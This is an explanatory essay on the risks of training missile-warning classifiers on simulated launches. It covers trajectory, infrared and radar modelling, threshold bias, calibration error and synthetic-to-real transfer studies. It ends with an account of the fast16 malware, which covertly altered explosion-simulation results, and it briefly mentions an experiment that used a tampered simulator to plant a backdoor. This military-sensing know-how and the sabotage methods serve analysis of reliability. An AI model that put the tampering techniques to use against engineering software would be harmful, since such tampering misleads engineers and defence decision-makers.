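A hypothetical rocket would gain 8.4 km/s in empty space but loses 1.4 km/s to gravity and drag, so it burns out at 7.0 km/s and an angle of 25°. The formula gives a range of about 8,910 km. If the developer enters an exhaust velocity 1% too high, the ideal speed also rises by 1%, or 84 m/s. If the losses stay roughly the same, the burnout speed is 1.2% too high and the range becomes about 9,340 km, which moves the landing point by 430 km.

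The Earth curves away beneath the missile, giving it farther to fall, so the same mistake adds 4.8% to its range. On a flat Earth, range would grow with the square of speed and the mistake would add 2.4%. The effect of curvature grows with speed, and Convair notes that the error becomes infinite for a circular orbit.

How much this matters depends on the label. A 1.2% error in speed may have little effect on a classifier that only has to recognise a launch. But if the training examples are labelled with the country under attack, an error of 430 km can make many of those labels wrong.

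A developer can check a trajectory against published figures. For one test case in a thesis, López García took some inputs from a published study and chose others to produce the expected burnout altitude and burn time. That choice ensured that both results fell within the published ranges, though López García treats this as confirmation. A comparison with an Indian anti-satellite test was more informative. López García adjusted the exhaust velocities to match the reported altitude, timing and final speed, then checked the distance covered over the ground, which came within about 3% of an estimate made from public information.

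### What the radar receives

A radar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. The strength of the echo relative to the receiver's own noise follows from the radar range equation:

S/N = P G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ D⁴ k T<sub>s</sub> B L).

P is the transmitted power, G is the antenna's gain (how tightly it concentrates the beam), λ is the wavelength and D is the distance. The noise depends on Boltzmann's constant k, the system's noise temperature T<sub>s</sub> and the bandwidth B, while L accounts for losses. The signal spreads out both on the way to the missile and on the way back, so doubling the distance makes the echo 16 times weaker.

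The remaining quantity, σ, is the radar cross-section. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *The Design of the 1D CNN–GRU Network Based on the RCS*, give the standard definition:

σ = lim<sub>D→∞</sub> 4πD² |E<sub>s</sub>/E<sub>i</sub>|²,

where E<sub>i</sub> is the strength of the radar wave's electric field when it reaches the object and E<sub>s</sub> the strength of the returning field at the receiver. The result is an area, but it can differ enormously from the object's physical size. A large metal sphere with a silhouette of one square metre has a cross-section of about 1 m². A flat, square metal plate of the same area, facing the radar squarely, has a cross-section of 4πA²/λ², or about 1,260 m² at a wavelength of 10 cm. Tilt the plate by three degrees and its main reflection almost vanishes in the direction of the radar.

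Computing σ exactly means solving Maxwell's equations, the laws of electromagnetism, over the whole surface. Developers often divide the surface into patches about a tenth of a wavelength across. At a wavelength of 3 cm, for example, a cylinder 10 m long and 1 m wide needs more than three million patches, and each one affects all the others. For objects much larger than the wavelength, developers usually use approximations. Geometric optics treats the radar wave as rays of light. Physical optics assumes that each illuminated patch carries the current that a large flat sheet would carry there, and that patches in shadow carry none. Further corrections add the waves that scatter from edges and tips.

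These approximations work well for strong reflections from smooth surfaces. They are less reliable for waves that bounce around inside a nozzle or creep along the body, and for views in which small joints and edges produce most of the echo. A simulator that is accurate from the side may therefore be inaccurate from the front. The output is usually a table of σ for every viewing angle and frequency of interest, and the simulator looks up values in this table during the simulated flight.

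The viewing angle keeps changing even if the missile travels in a straight line, because a coasting object often spins and wobbles. If its long axis traces a cone of half-angle β around a fixed direction, and that direction makes an angle α with the radar's line of sight, then the viewing angle θ follows

cos θ = cos α cos β + sin α sin β cos(Ωt),

where Ω is the rate of the wobble and t is time. With invented values of 60° for α and 5° for β, θ swings between 55° and 65°, and the echo rises and falls as the simulator reads different entries in its table. Motion also shifts the echo's frequency, which is the Doppler effect. Parts that rotate add smaller shifts of their own, called micro-Doppler. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) describes how a drone's rotor blades produce these patterns, and mentions research that used them to tell loaded drones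 from unloaded ones. For a missile, the wobble depends on how its mass is distributed and how it separated from its booster, and both are difficult to learn from outside.

The simulator then adds noise and imitates the radar's tracking software. Noise matters a great deal for a classifier that uses speed or acceleration, because calculating either from a series of positions magnifies the errors. For example, if each position has a random error of 10 m and the radar records one position a second, subtracting consecutive positions gives speed errors of about 14 m/s. Subtracting consecutive speeds gives acceleration errors of about 24 m/s², more than twice the acceleration due to gravity.

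A tracking filter smooths the measurements. Eckert (2020), in *On the Classification of Intermediate Range Missiles During Launch*, a thesis at Auburn University, added noise from common radar equations to simulated flights and passed them through an alpha-beta filter. This filter predicts the next position from the current position and speed, then corrects both by fixed fractions of the prediction error e:

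x<sub>new</sub> = x<sub>predicted</sub> + αe,  v<sub>new</sub> = v<sub>predicted</sub> + (β/Δt)e.

Here α and β are the filter's settings, not angles, and Δt is the time between measurements. The filter assumes constant speed between measurements, so it lags behind a missile that is accelerating. For example, with illustrative values of 0.5 for α, 0.2 for β, one measurement a second and an acceleration of 30 m/s², the estimated position settles about 75 m behind the true one. A classifier trained on such tracks learns the lag along with the missile's motion. If engineers later change the filter in the real radar, its tracks will no longer match the training data, even if the simulator's flight equations are correct.

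### Turning one missile description into thousands of launches

A threat representation may describe a single missile type, but training requires many different launches of it. Monte Carlo sampling supplies them. The developer gives each uncertain quantity a range and a probability distribution, and the computer draws a random value for each. The simulator computes one launch from that set of values and attaches the label, then repeats the process with new values. In symbols, launch i is

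x<sub>i</sub> = s(θ<sub>i</sub>, ε<sub>i</sub>), with θ<sub>i</sub> drawn from p(θ),

where s is the simulator, θ<sub>i</sub> the drawn values for quantities such as mass, exhaust velocity, steering and launch site, and ε<sub>i</sub> the sensor noise. The label is the same for every launch drawn from that threat representation.

Analysts choose the distribution p(θ), and their choice can exclude the true value of a parameter. Suppose they believe they know an exhaust velocity to within 2% and sample only from that range, but the true value is 3% above their estimate. No simulation will use the true value, however many launches they run. The random error in the average result shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of launches, but the error caused by the wrong range remains.

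Even when the range for each quantity includes the real missile's value, a training set can lack launches that resemble that missile. If the missile lies in the top tenth of the range for each of six independent quantities, only one simulated launch in a million will resemble it in all six, and a set of 10,000 will probably contain none. Drawing each quantity independently can also produce missiles that no engineer would build, such as one with a very heavy body and a very weak motor.

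López García built a database of about 22,500 trajectories by stepping through chosen values instead of drawing them at random. It contains about 7,000 ballistic missile flights, 8,500 anti-satellite flights and 7,000 space launches. The database is large but less varied than its size suggests, because all the intercontinental missiles are variations on one American design, all the anti-satellite weapons are variations on one Indian design, and the space launches use only three rockets. For single-stage missiles, López García varied one quantity at a time. For intercontinental missiles, López García skipped this step and mostly repeated each trajectory in every compass direction.

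Some of the choices concern how an enemy would behave. López García reasons that attackers would normally avoid very steep trajectories because the missile takes longer to arrive and is easier to intercept. That is plausible for an attacker who worries about interception, but other researchers have included steep flights. All the ballistic missiles in the thesis are solid-fuelled and launched from the ground at two sites, so a classifier trained on this database would have no examples of submarine-launched missiles before it was used on real launches.

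Analysts can narrow the ranges by watching foreign tests, but different missiles can produce similar tracks. In *Machine learning–enabled missile system characterisation*, Larkin, Whitehouse and colleagues simulated 8,000 ballistic trajectories and trained a neural network to infer the missile's parameters from speed, position and altitude. The network recovered some parameters more accurately than others, and the researchers attribute part of the difficulty to "inherent ambiguities" in the problem. A threat representation can therefore reproduce every observed test flight and still be wrong about the missile. The error may appear only when the missile flies a different path.

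### Classifiers trained on simulated tracks and echoes

For comparison, *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment*, a 2021 paper by Dichter funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, used data from real launches. It collected altitude and speed from the public webcasts of 122 launches by three rocket manufacturers. Its classifier compares a new launch with the stored ones, stretching or compressing time where that improves the match, and takes a weighted vote among the three most similar. It predicts the manufacturer and whether the rocket is heading for a suborbital path, a low orbit or somewhere higher. In tests that compared each launch only with the others, the best version was wrong about 12% of the time on each task. It almost always recognised suborbital flights, but only nine of the 122 launches were suborbital.

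Dichter blames many of the errors on sparse data, because the archive has no close match for an unusual launch. Dichter proposes simulating launches to fill the gap, and estimates that covering one rocket's range of performance takes thousands of examples. The paper cites several groups that had already used simulation this way, including Singh and colleagues, who trained a neural network on simulated flights to distinguish five types of ballistic missile on normal, high and low trajectories.

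López García's classifier also labels a trajectory by a vote among its nearest neighbours, but it uses 25 neighbours from the simulated database. In most tests, López García used 60% of the trajectories as the reference set and tested the classifier on 1,000 of the rest. With perfect measurements of speed and flight angle, accuracy fell as the rockets approached an altitude of about 100 km, where the groups overlapped. The classifier's most common mistake was to label a ballistic missile as a space launch. Adding acceleration helped substantially, and combining the evidence from the whole flight so far raised accuracy to 100% at several altitudes. In the few remaining errors, the classifier confused ballistic missiles with anti-satellite weapons.

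López García then replaced the perfect measurements with simulated sightings from infrared satellites, which give direction but not distance. Each sighting included random error, and the software combined views from several satellites to estimate position. Accuracy dropped, especially early in the flight, and recovered as measurements accumulated. The errors were independent and averaged zero, so the test did not cover a satellite whose pointing is consistently off. The test also left out plume brightness and assumed that satellites could follow every rocket continuously once it climbed above the main clouds.

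A real launch may not produce such high scores, for two reasons. The reference set and the test set came from the same simulator, and many trajectories differ mainly in compass direction, so a random split probably puts near-copies of the same flight in both sets. Hamp and colleagues avoided a similar problem with motor spectra by leaving out one motor type at a time. The acceleration caps may also have made the task easier, because acceleration was the measurement that best separated ballistic missiles from space launchers. López García allows missiles a much higher maximum than launchers, for which the limit protects passengers, payload and structure. The difference is realistic in general, but its exact size is an assumption.

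Radar studies report similarly high figures. Kim and colleagues simulated how six classes of missile, loosely based on North Korean ones, would appear to three radars at different frequencies while coasting. Some classes had the same shape but different trajectories, and one pair had the same trajectory but different shapes. A neural network for time-series data identified the class from the varying radar cross-section with 99.50% accuracy, and scored 99.40% in a further test with a new class. It also handled added noise better than two other networks. These results show that the simulated classes can be told apart, but whether real missiles could be depends on how closely the simulated shapes and motions match them.

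The US Army has supported this kind of research for years. *Using a Kernel Adatron for Object Classification with RCS Data* (2010) acknowledges support from the Army's space and missile command and credits two colleagues with supplying the simulated radar data. This shows official interest in training classifiers on simulated echoes, but not that any operational radar uses such a classifier.

All these classifiers have trouble with objects missing from their training data. In *Radar Cross Section Based Statistical Recognition of UAVs at Microwave Frequencies* (2021), researchers trained a system on the radar cross-sections of five drones and then tested it on a sixth. They conclude that any attempt to classify an object unlike anything in the database will give a wrong answer, and they call this a fundamental limitation of supervised learning. Developers can reduce the risk by adding an "unknown"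 category or a confidence threshold, though the researchers point out that the list of possible unknown objects is endless.

### One threat representation behind several sensors

Satellite and radar simulators use different equations but may start from the same description of the missile. The table shows how one input can affect all three kinds of simulator. These links follow from the physics, but how closely any American simulators share their inputs is an inference.

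| Input | Infrared | Trajectory | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propellant | Plume temperature and composition | Exhaust velocity | Position and speed of the echo |
| Burn time and stages | When the plume appears, changes and stops | Speed and altitude at burnout | When and where the object comes into view |
| Body shape | Airflow around the plume | Drag | Radar cross-section |
| Steering | Altitude and viewing angle | Flight path | Viewing angle |

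Published simulators share inputs on a smaller scale. ONERA's infrared chain passes a computed trajectory to the program that calculates the plume. Kim and colleagues used the same shape and trajectory for all three radars, and López García used the same computed flight for all the satellites. Sharing inputs makes sense because a simulation that gave the satellite and the radar different missiles would be useless for testing how they work together. No public source establishes that the simulators behind American satellite and radar software use a common threat representation, but an organisation that wants consistent tests has good reason to arrange it.

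Agreement between the sensors is weaker evidence when their training data share a threat representation. Suppose, for illustration, that a satellite classifier and a radar classifier each miss 1% of launches for unrelated reasons. Both would then miss the same launch about once in 10,000. If there is also a 0.5% chance that the threat representation is wrong in a way that makes both fail, the chance that both miss rises to about 0.51%, which is roughly one in 200 and about 50 times higher. Simulated tests would not reveal this increase if the test launches came from the same threat representation, because both classifiers would recognise the missile that the analysts had described.

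Some errors would still affect only one sensor. Wrong optical data for alumina changes only the infrared image, and a poor approximation for edges changes only the radar echo. A radar can also detect a large object and calculate where it will land without identifying the type of missile. Shared inputs are therefore more dangerous where software uses a missile's expected appearance or motion to decide which detections to discard.

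## How a small simulator error becomes a missed or false warning

Many classifiers give each event a score and raise an alert if the score is above a threshold. Developers set the threshold using the scores of their training examples. If simulated launches score higher or lower than real ones, the threshold will be wrong, and testing on more simulated launches won't reveal the mistake.

### A threshold in the wrong place

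Take an invented classifier whose score is the signal-to-noise ratio of a faint infrared source. Harmless events average 0 and simulated launches average 3. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The developer wants equal rates of misses and false alarms, so the threshold goes halfway between the averages, at 1.5. The share of simulated launches that score too low is

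Φ(1.5 − 3) = Φ(−1.5) = 6.7%,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. The false alarm rate is also 6.7%.

If real launches average 2.5 instead of the simulated 3, the real miss rate is Φ(1.5 − 2.5) = 15.9%. A synthetic test still gives 6.7%, because its launches come from the same simulator.

An average of 3 instead of 2.5 means that the simulated plumes are 20% too bright, and a small physical mistake can cause an error of that size. If the temperature of the 1,500-kelvin plume described earlier is set 5% too high, by accident or on purpose, its simulated brightness at 2.7 µm rises by about 19%.

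With the opposite error, simulated launches average 2.5 and real ones 3. The developer sets the threshold at 1.25, and false alarms rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. The miss rate on real launches falls to 4.0%, although it is 10.6% in the synthetic test.

| Simulated average | Real average | Threshold | Misses in synthetic test | Real misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
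| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| 2.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 10.6% | 4.0% | 10.6% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 10.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% |

Misses rise from 6.7% to 15.9% for two reasons. Real launches are dimmer than the developer expected, so even with a perfect simulator, 10.6% of them would have been missed. The misplaced threshold adds 5.3 percentage points, which raises that to 15.9%.

False alarms are easier to notice than misses because harmless events are so common. Operators could soon measure a false-alarm rate of 10.6%. But the developer would already have expected that rate and accepted it in order to catch dim launches. From the rate alone, operators could not tell that real launches are brighter than the simulated ones and that the threshold could safely be higher.

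Missile-warning software would need far fewer false alarms than this, and the same bias can then raise the miss rate by a larger factor. Suppose simulated launches average 6 and the developer allows one false alarm per thousand harmless events, which puts the threshold at about 3.09. The simulated miss rate is 0.18%, but if real launches average 5.5, the true miss rate is 0.80%, more than four times as high.

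### Why more synthetic examples do not help

When a developer estimates the average score of real launches from n simulated ones, the expected squared error is

b² + σ²/n,

where b is the simulator's bias, the difference between the simulated and real averages, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Only the second term shrinks as n grows. With b = 0.5 and σ = 1, the total is 0.26 for 100 launches and 0.2501 for 10,000. A hundred times as many examples remove less than 4% of it. They also make the developer more certain of a threshold of 1.5 when the right one is 1.25.

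Developers usually hold out some examples, which means keeping them out of training and using them to test the finished classifier. This catches overfitting, where a classifier has memorised its training examples and fails on new ones. It can't catch a bias that the training and test examples share. If R is the classifier's error rate, then

R<sub>real</sub> = R<sub>simulated</sub> + (R<sub>real</sub> − R<sub>simulated</sub>).

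A held-out synthetic test estimates only R<sub>simulated</sub>. In the first example, the real miss rate of 15.9% is the simulated 6.7% plus a gap of 9.2 points. A million synthetic test launches would measure the 6.7% to within a few hundredths of a point, but measuring the gap requires launches that did not come from the simulator.

### How calibration can fit the data with the wrong parameters

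Developers have some live data, so they can calibrate the simulator by adjusting its parameters until the output matches the measurements. A good match does not prove that the parameters are right, because one error can offset another.

Suppose, for illustration, that a plume's true temperature is 1,500 kelvin and that the simulator's absorption coefficient is 20% too low at 2.7 µm but correct at 4.3 µm. A thin plume's radiance is roughly proportional to the coefficient multiplied by the Planck function, so the simulated plume is 20% dimmer at 2.7 µm than an analyst's measurement. The analyst corrects this by raising the simulated temperature to about 1,597 kelvin. The simulator now matches the measurement, but its plume is 17% too bright at 4.3 µm. It also makes a thick plume 25% too bright at 2.7 µm, because a thick plume's radiance is close to the Planck limit, which depends on the temperature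 and hardly on the coefficient.

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a way to allow for such errors. Ordinary calibration assumes that the simulator would match reality if only its parameters were right. They added a term for whatever remains wrong even with the best parameters:

z<sub>i</sub> = s(c<sub>i</sub>, θ) + δ(c<sub>i</sub>) + ε<sub>i</sub>.

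Here z<sub>i</sub> is a measurement, c<sub>i</sub> is the set of conditions for that measurement, such as altitude and viewing angle, and s(c<sub>i</sub>, θ) is the simulator's output with parameters θ. The measurement error is ε<sub>i</sub>. The new term, δ(c<sub>i</sub>), is the discrepancy. Kennedy and O'Hagan treated it as a Gaussian process, a statistical description of an unknown smooth curve.

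*UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) uses an imaginary machine to show what goes wrong without this term. The simulator assumes that effort x produces work βx. The true value of β is 0.65, but friction reduces the machine's real output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). An analyst with unlimited measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4 would estimate β as 0.565. Increasing the number of measurements from 11 to 91 changes the estimate from 0.562 to 0.571 and reduces its uncertainty from 0.029 to 0.012, so the analyst becomes more confident in a wrong value.

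No single value of β can make up for the missing friction. By O'Hagan's formula, the fitted simulator's prediction is within 0.1% of the real output at an effort of 3, but it is 13% too high at 6, just outside the measured range, and 74% too high at 20. With the true β, the prediction at 20 would be double the real output.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan tested the discrepancy term on the same machine in a 2014 paper, *Learning about physical parameters*. The term gave correct predictions within the range of the data, but it did not recover the true β, because any value of β can fit the measurements when combined with some discrepancy. They obtained the true value only after adding realistic information about the discrepancy. In O'Hagan's version, this information is that friction has no effect at zero effort and reduces the output more and more as effort increases.

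Extrapolation is harder still, because there are no data outside the measured range to estimate the discrepancy, and the prediction falls back on the calibrated simulator. For a foreign missile, the measured range may cover only a few test flights along familiar paths. mogp-emulator's *Discussion: Expert Assessment of Model Discrepancy*, part of the documentation for a statistical software package, points to expert judgement when observations are this scarce. Experts can contribute real knowledge, such as Bobba's suspicion that the standard optical data for alumina were wrong. But if those experts also wrote the threat representation, their judgement of its errors is not independent.

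### From synthetic training images to measured ones

In the experiments below, researchers trained classifiers on synthetic images of vehicles, drones or ships and tested them on real images. The results show that the gap between synthetic and real data can be substantial, but not how large it is in missile warning, because none of the experiments involved missile launches.

Some of the most carefully controlled results come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from many pulses sent by a moving antenna. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) used two French programs, MOCEM and Salsa, to simulate images of ten types of military vehicle from MSTAR, a public set of measured radar images that is the usual test. They gave both programs the same 3D vehicle shapes and materials, and trained the same kind of classifier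 on each set of simulated images. Accuracy on the measured images was 80.6% with MOCEM and 86.4% with Salsa. Both programs use geometric and physical optics and differ mainly in how they find and calculate reflections, so a fairly narrow difference in design changed accuracy by nearly six points.

The team also reports similar results on a second set of measurements it had not seen beforehand. This is reassuring because several team members work for Scalian, which developed both simulators.

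In a follow-up, *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) varied the assumptions within Salsa. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground before returning, and the roughness of the ground affects the echo. Without these bounces in the synthetic training images, accuracy on MSTAR was 77.9%. Adding them with flat ground raised it to 79.4%, and rough ground gave between 82.3% and 86.4%, depending on the type. Tracing one-hundredth as many rays cut the computing time from about seven hours to seven minutes without reducing accuracy. The researchers needed measured images to find out which simplifications reduced accuracy.

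In the follow-up, classifiers trained on nine types of rough ground averaged 93.6% on new synthetic images but 87% on measured ones. The researchers had distorted the synthetic test images to imitate the gap between simulation and reality, so the classifiers would probably have scored even higher on an ordinary held-out test.

MSTAR is an easy test in some respects. Camus and colleagues believe all its vehicles stood in the same field. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduces a larger radar dataset, cautions that good results under MSTAR's ideal conditions do not show that the recognition problem is solved.

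*Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* compares training on 20,000 synthetic images with training on 100 real ones. The detectors were tested on 3,000 other real images. The table gives results for the large versions of two detectors, RF-DETR and YOLOv13. Scores run from 0 to 1 and fall when a detector misses drones or reports false ones. The loose measure counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half, while the strict measure also gives higher scores for tighter fits.

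| Detector and measure | Synthetic only | Real only | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR, strict | 0.463 | 0.698 | 0.713 |
| RF-DETR, loose | 0.880 | 0.972 | 0.976 |
| YOLOv13, strict | 0.382 | 0.593 | 0.656 |
| YOLOv13, loose | 0.734 | 0.834 | 0.897 |

Training on the 100 real images gave better results than training on the 20,000 synthetic ones for every size of both detectors, but not for an older detector, Faster R-CNN, which learned almost nothing from so few real images. All the detectors had already been trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. Adding synthetic images to the real ones improved RF-DETR only a little. The researchers did not repeat the training to see how much the scores vary by chance.

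These images were also based much less on physics than a plume simulator's output. An image generator made the backgrounds, and the simulated drones glowed too evenly. Edge sharpness within the target varied more than four times as much in the real images. The low scores in the first column are therefore weak evidence about what a good infrared simulator could achieve.

Earlier results varied widely. In 2020, Westlake and colleagues trained a ship detector without any real infrared images. It achieved an average precision of 99% and a recall (the share of true targets found) of 93% on real infrared video. The training data included some ordinary photographs altered to look like infrared, which improved the result markedly. But the test used frames from a single video sequence, which resemble each other.

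For radar, a team led by Inkawhich reached almost 95% accuracy in 2021 with the SAMPLE dataset, whose makers had carefully matched the synthetic images to the vehicles they measured. According to Camus and colleagues, the same methods fell to 66% in a slightly less favourable test. Their explanation is that a developer will rarely have such exact information about the real target. They were promoting a rival method, but this is plausible, especially for a foreign missile.

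### Varying the simulator's parameters

One remedy, called domain randomisation, is to vary the simulator's parameters so widely that reality is likely to fall within the range. Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues (2024) note in *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning* that even unrealistic variations can help. Classifiers often learn shortcuts that work only in the training data, and variation can make those shortcuts less reliable.

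The radar experiments are good evidence for this. Camus and colleagues chose a ground surface at random each time the training procedure used an image. The resulting classifiers averaged 86.5% accuracy on measured images, the same as classifiers trained on the best single surface, which the researchers could have identified only by using measured images. Combining the predictions of five classifiers raised accuracy to 87%. Classifiers trained on one surface lost an average of 3.7 points on synthetic images with a different one. The extra images took little computing time, since Salsa produced 648,000 in less than four hours on one graphics processor.

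But variation can't supply physics that the simulator leaves out. If Salsa had ignored reflections between the vehicle and the ground, changing the ground's roughness would not have added them. Combining simulators can fill some of these gaps if their errors differ. Training on both MOCEM and Salsa raised accuracy to 87.9%, 1.6 points higher than training on Salsa alone. Both programs used the same vehicle shapes, so any mistake in a shape would have affected both sets of images, just as a wrong threat representation would affect every simulator that uses it.

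Wider variation can also increase false alarms. In the threshold example, suppose the developer allows for uncertainty by varying the average launch score around 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of simulated launches then have a total standard deviation of about 1.41, and the score at which a launch and a harmless event are equally likely drops from 1.5 to about 1.40. If real launches are dimmer than simulated and average 2.5, misses fall from 15.9% to 13.6%. False alarms rise from 6.7% to 8.0%, and would rise by the same amount if the simulator had been right.

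Some variety in synthetic images may not help. In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, the synthetic images scored 135 on a measure of visual diversity, against 40 for the real test images. Most of the excess came from detailed backgrounds that a real infrared camera would have blurred into low contrast. The researchers suggest that this extra detail widened the gap between the synthetic and real images.

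Some features of a simulation are also easier to vary than others. Heslinga and colleagues note that a vehicle's orientation is simple to change, while new appearances or camouflage can take a lot of work. A missile simulator can likewise produce any viewing angle easily, but a developer has to think of an unfamiliar propellant before adding it.

### Fine-tuning on live data

Fine-tuning means training a classifier on synthetic examples and then on a smaller set of measured ones. In the drone study, fine-tuning beat training on the real images alone for every detector under the strict measure. It beat purely synthetic training by a much larger margin, which was 0.25 for the large RF-DETR.

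The order in which a detector trains on real and synthetic images matters. *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition* (2024) trained a tank detector on 508 real photographs and two sets of synthetic images, one from a game engine and one from an image generator. Mixing real and synthetic images gave scores of 0.700 and 0.719 on real test photographs. Training on synthetic images first and real ones second gave almost the same scores, 0.695 and 0.716. Training on real images first and synthetic ones second brought no significant improvement, probably because the detector lost some of what it had learned about real tanks when it trained on the synthetic images.

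Real data can also help without covering every case. In *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, the real training images showed vehicles roughly from the front and rear, while the test images showed them from the side. Adding synthetic side views produced the improvement described earlier. The detector could learn how the camera records a vehicle from the real images, and learn the missing angles from the synthetic ones. A missile-warning developer might hope to do the same, using space launches and test flights to capture the sensor's behaviour and a simulator to supply the rare missiles. But a missile with a different propellant may differ more from the real launch data than a vehicle's side differs from its front and rear.

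In their 2025 paper, Camus and colleagues suggest that measured images are less useful for training than for adjusting the simulator and checking the classifier. They did not test this against fine-tuning, and their result was already high without any measured training images. The drone researchers' synthetic images came from a much less physics-based source, so they had more to gain from real ones.

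Measured data from one sensor may not suit another. The drone researchers took their fine-tuning and test images from partly different public datasets. The brightness distributions of these two sets of real images differed nearly two-thirds as much as those of the synthetic images and the test set. The researchers attribute much of this to each camera's automatic contrast adjustment. Launches recorded by an older satellite could therefore be an imperfect guide to what a new one will record.

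Fine-tuning also depends on having the right live data. Data from space launches and regional missiles can correct simulator errors that also affect simulations of an intercontinental attack, such as a poor description of the sensor's noise, but not a wrong assumption about a missile that has never flown within the sensor's view. Any live launch used for fine-tuning can no longer serve as an independent test of the classifier.

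## Deliberate tampering with simulators: one real case and one experiment

An attacker who wanted a classifier to fail could introduce the same kinds of simulator error on purpose. In April 2026, security researchers published an analysis of fast16, malware from about 2005 that could falsify the results of physics simulators used in engineering. Two months earlier, academic researchers reported an experiment in which they used an altered simulator to plant a backdoor in software trained on it. Neither involved missile warning, but both are evidence of how such tampering works and how hard it is to notice.

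### Which programs fast16 altered

The first public analysis was *fast16* (2026), by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. The malware's components carry build dates from June to August 2005. Programmers can fake such dates, but these fit the other evidence. The tampering component will not run on Windows 7 or later, and the programs that best match its targets date from the mid-2000s.

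Fast16 changed a program's instructions as the computer read them from disk, so a review of the simulator developer's source code would have found no fault. SentinelLABS counted 101 rules for recognising and changing particular sequences of instructions. Most of the sequences were ordinary ones that control which part of a program runs next, but one inserted block scaled numbers in the program's internal arrays. That block would be no use for stealing information or reaching other computers, so the researchers concluded that the purpose was sabotage.

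To find likely targets, SentinelLABS ran the rules against a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. The strongest matches were LS-DYNA 970, which simulates crashes and explosions, the structural-engineering program PKPM, and MOHID, which simulates the movement of water. Different programs can contain similar instructions, so these matches were only suggestive, and SentinelLABS acknowledged that it had not identified all the targets. *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), published a few days later on the reverse engineer's blog Reversemode, found that a version of LS-DYNA from about 2005 matched several of the rules, but it still lacked "solid evidence" that this version was the target.

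*Fast16*, published in May by Symantec, another security company, answered most of the question. It confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and identified AUTODYN, which also simulates explosions, as another. Its evidence is more specific than a matching pattern, because the malware checks for numerical settings that the two programs use to describe explosives and for a piece of text that occurs in AUTODYN.

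The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026) compares the two lists, and only LS-DYNA appears on both. Symantec does not name PKPM or MOHID, though it acknowledges that some of the rules could belong to other programs. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, for which the journalist Kim Zetter interviewed Symantec's researchers, reports that there may be a third target they could not identify. The case for LS-DYNA and AUTODYN as targets is strong, but PKPM and MOHID now look like weak candidates.

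### Correct results except under chosen conditions

According to Symantec, Fast16 tampered only with full-scale simulations of explosions. It did so only if the user had chosen certain settings, and only after a simulated quantity had passed a set level. Symantec concludes from these conditions that the target was almost certainly nuclear weapons research.

An infected computer would have given correct results for a simulated car crash, and for a simple explosives test problem that never reached the set level. Accidental errors can also lie outside the conditions a developer has checked, as the missing friction did in O'Hagan's imaginary machine. But an attacker who knows which conditions the developer checks can deliberately put the error outside them.

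Reversemode's *Did Israel Present a Video of Fast16 in Action?* suggests that the attackers chose a range of conditions for which few published measurements exist. An engineer who suspected a result in that range would have had little to compare it with, while the attackers probably had much better data of their own. A developer simulating a foreign missile is in a similar position, because the simulator matters most in conditions for which there is no live data.

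Once the conditions were met, the malware gradually reduced the simulator's output. According to Reversemode's first analysis, it left the value unchanged up to a starting level. Above that level, it multiplied the value by a fraction that fell linearly until an end level, then stayed constant. Symantec found final fractions of 42%, 10%, 8% and 1%, depending on the program and the build.

The tampering could be subtler than these figures make it sound, because a simulation did not have to reach the end level. With the setting that ended at 1%, if a run got a tenth of the way from the starting level to the end level, the multiplier would be 1 − 0.1 × 0.99, or about 0.90. The malware would then have lowered the output by about 10% instead of 99%.

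The two analyses differ on how one of the three sets of changes worked. Symantec reports that this set, which it does not tie to a particular program, cut the output straight to 10% and kept it there. Reversemode reports that all three used the same gradual method.

A gradual change is harder to notice than a sudden one, which would appear as a step in a graph. It is also less likely to make the calculation fail. LS-DYNA and AUTODYN work in small time steps, like the trajectory simulator described earlier, so each altered value affects the next step. Reversemode points out that arbitrary changes would soon have produced warnings and errors. Even the gradual changes had side effects. In a Symantec test, lowering one output made another too high.

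Symantec sorted the 101 rules into nine or ten groups, each written for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN. This suggests that the operation lasted years and that the attackers had some way of learning which builds their victims were using. Zero Day reports that the attackers may have received new intelligence whenever the engineers changed versions.

### Signs that users noticed

Symantec gives two pieces of evidence that users may have noticed something wrong, and calls both "anecdotal". The first is that a group for an older build comes after a group for a newer one, which could mean that the users saw strange results, went back to the earlier version, and then had that version attacked too. This assumes that the attackers added the groups in the order they appear. Even if they did, the users may have returned to an old version for some other reason, such as finishing an old project.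 The second is the number of builds, which shows that the users changed versions fairly often, but that could be routine updating.

The further a simulation went, the more likely its results would have been to look wrong. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day that engineers would probably not have found a reduction of 1 to 5% unusual. With the setting that ended at 1% of the original value, a simulation would reach a 5% reduction about one-twentieth of the way to the end level. Symantec thinks the graphs might have seemed reasonable to a layman, but an expert could have noticed that the altered output no longer agreed with related quantities.

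SentinelLABS notes that repeating a calculation on a separate system would have exposed the tampering. But fast16 spread to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who doubted a result and reran the calculation on a colleague's machine would probably have got the same wrong answer.

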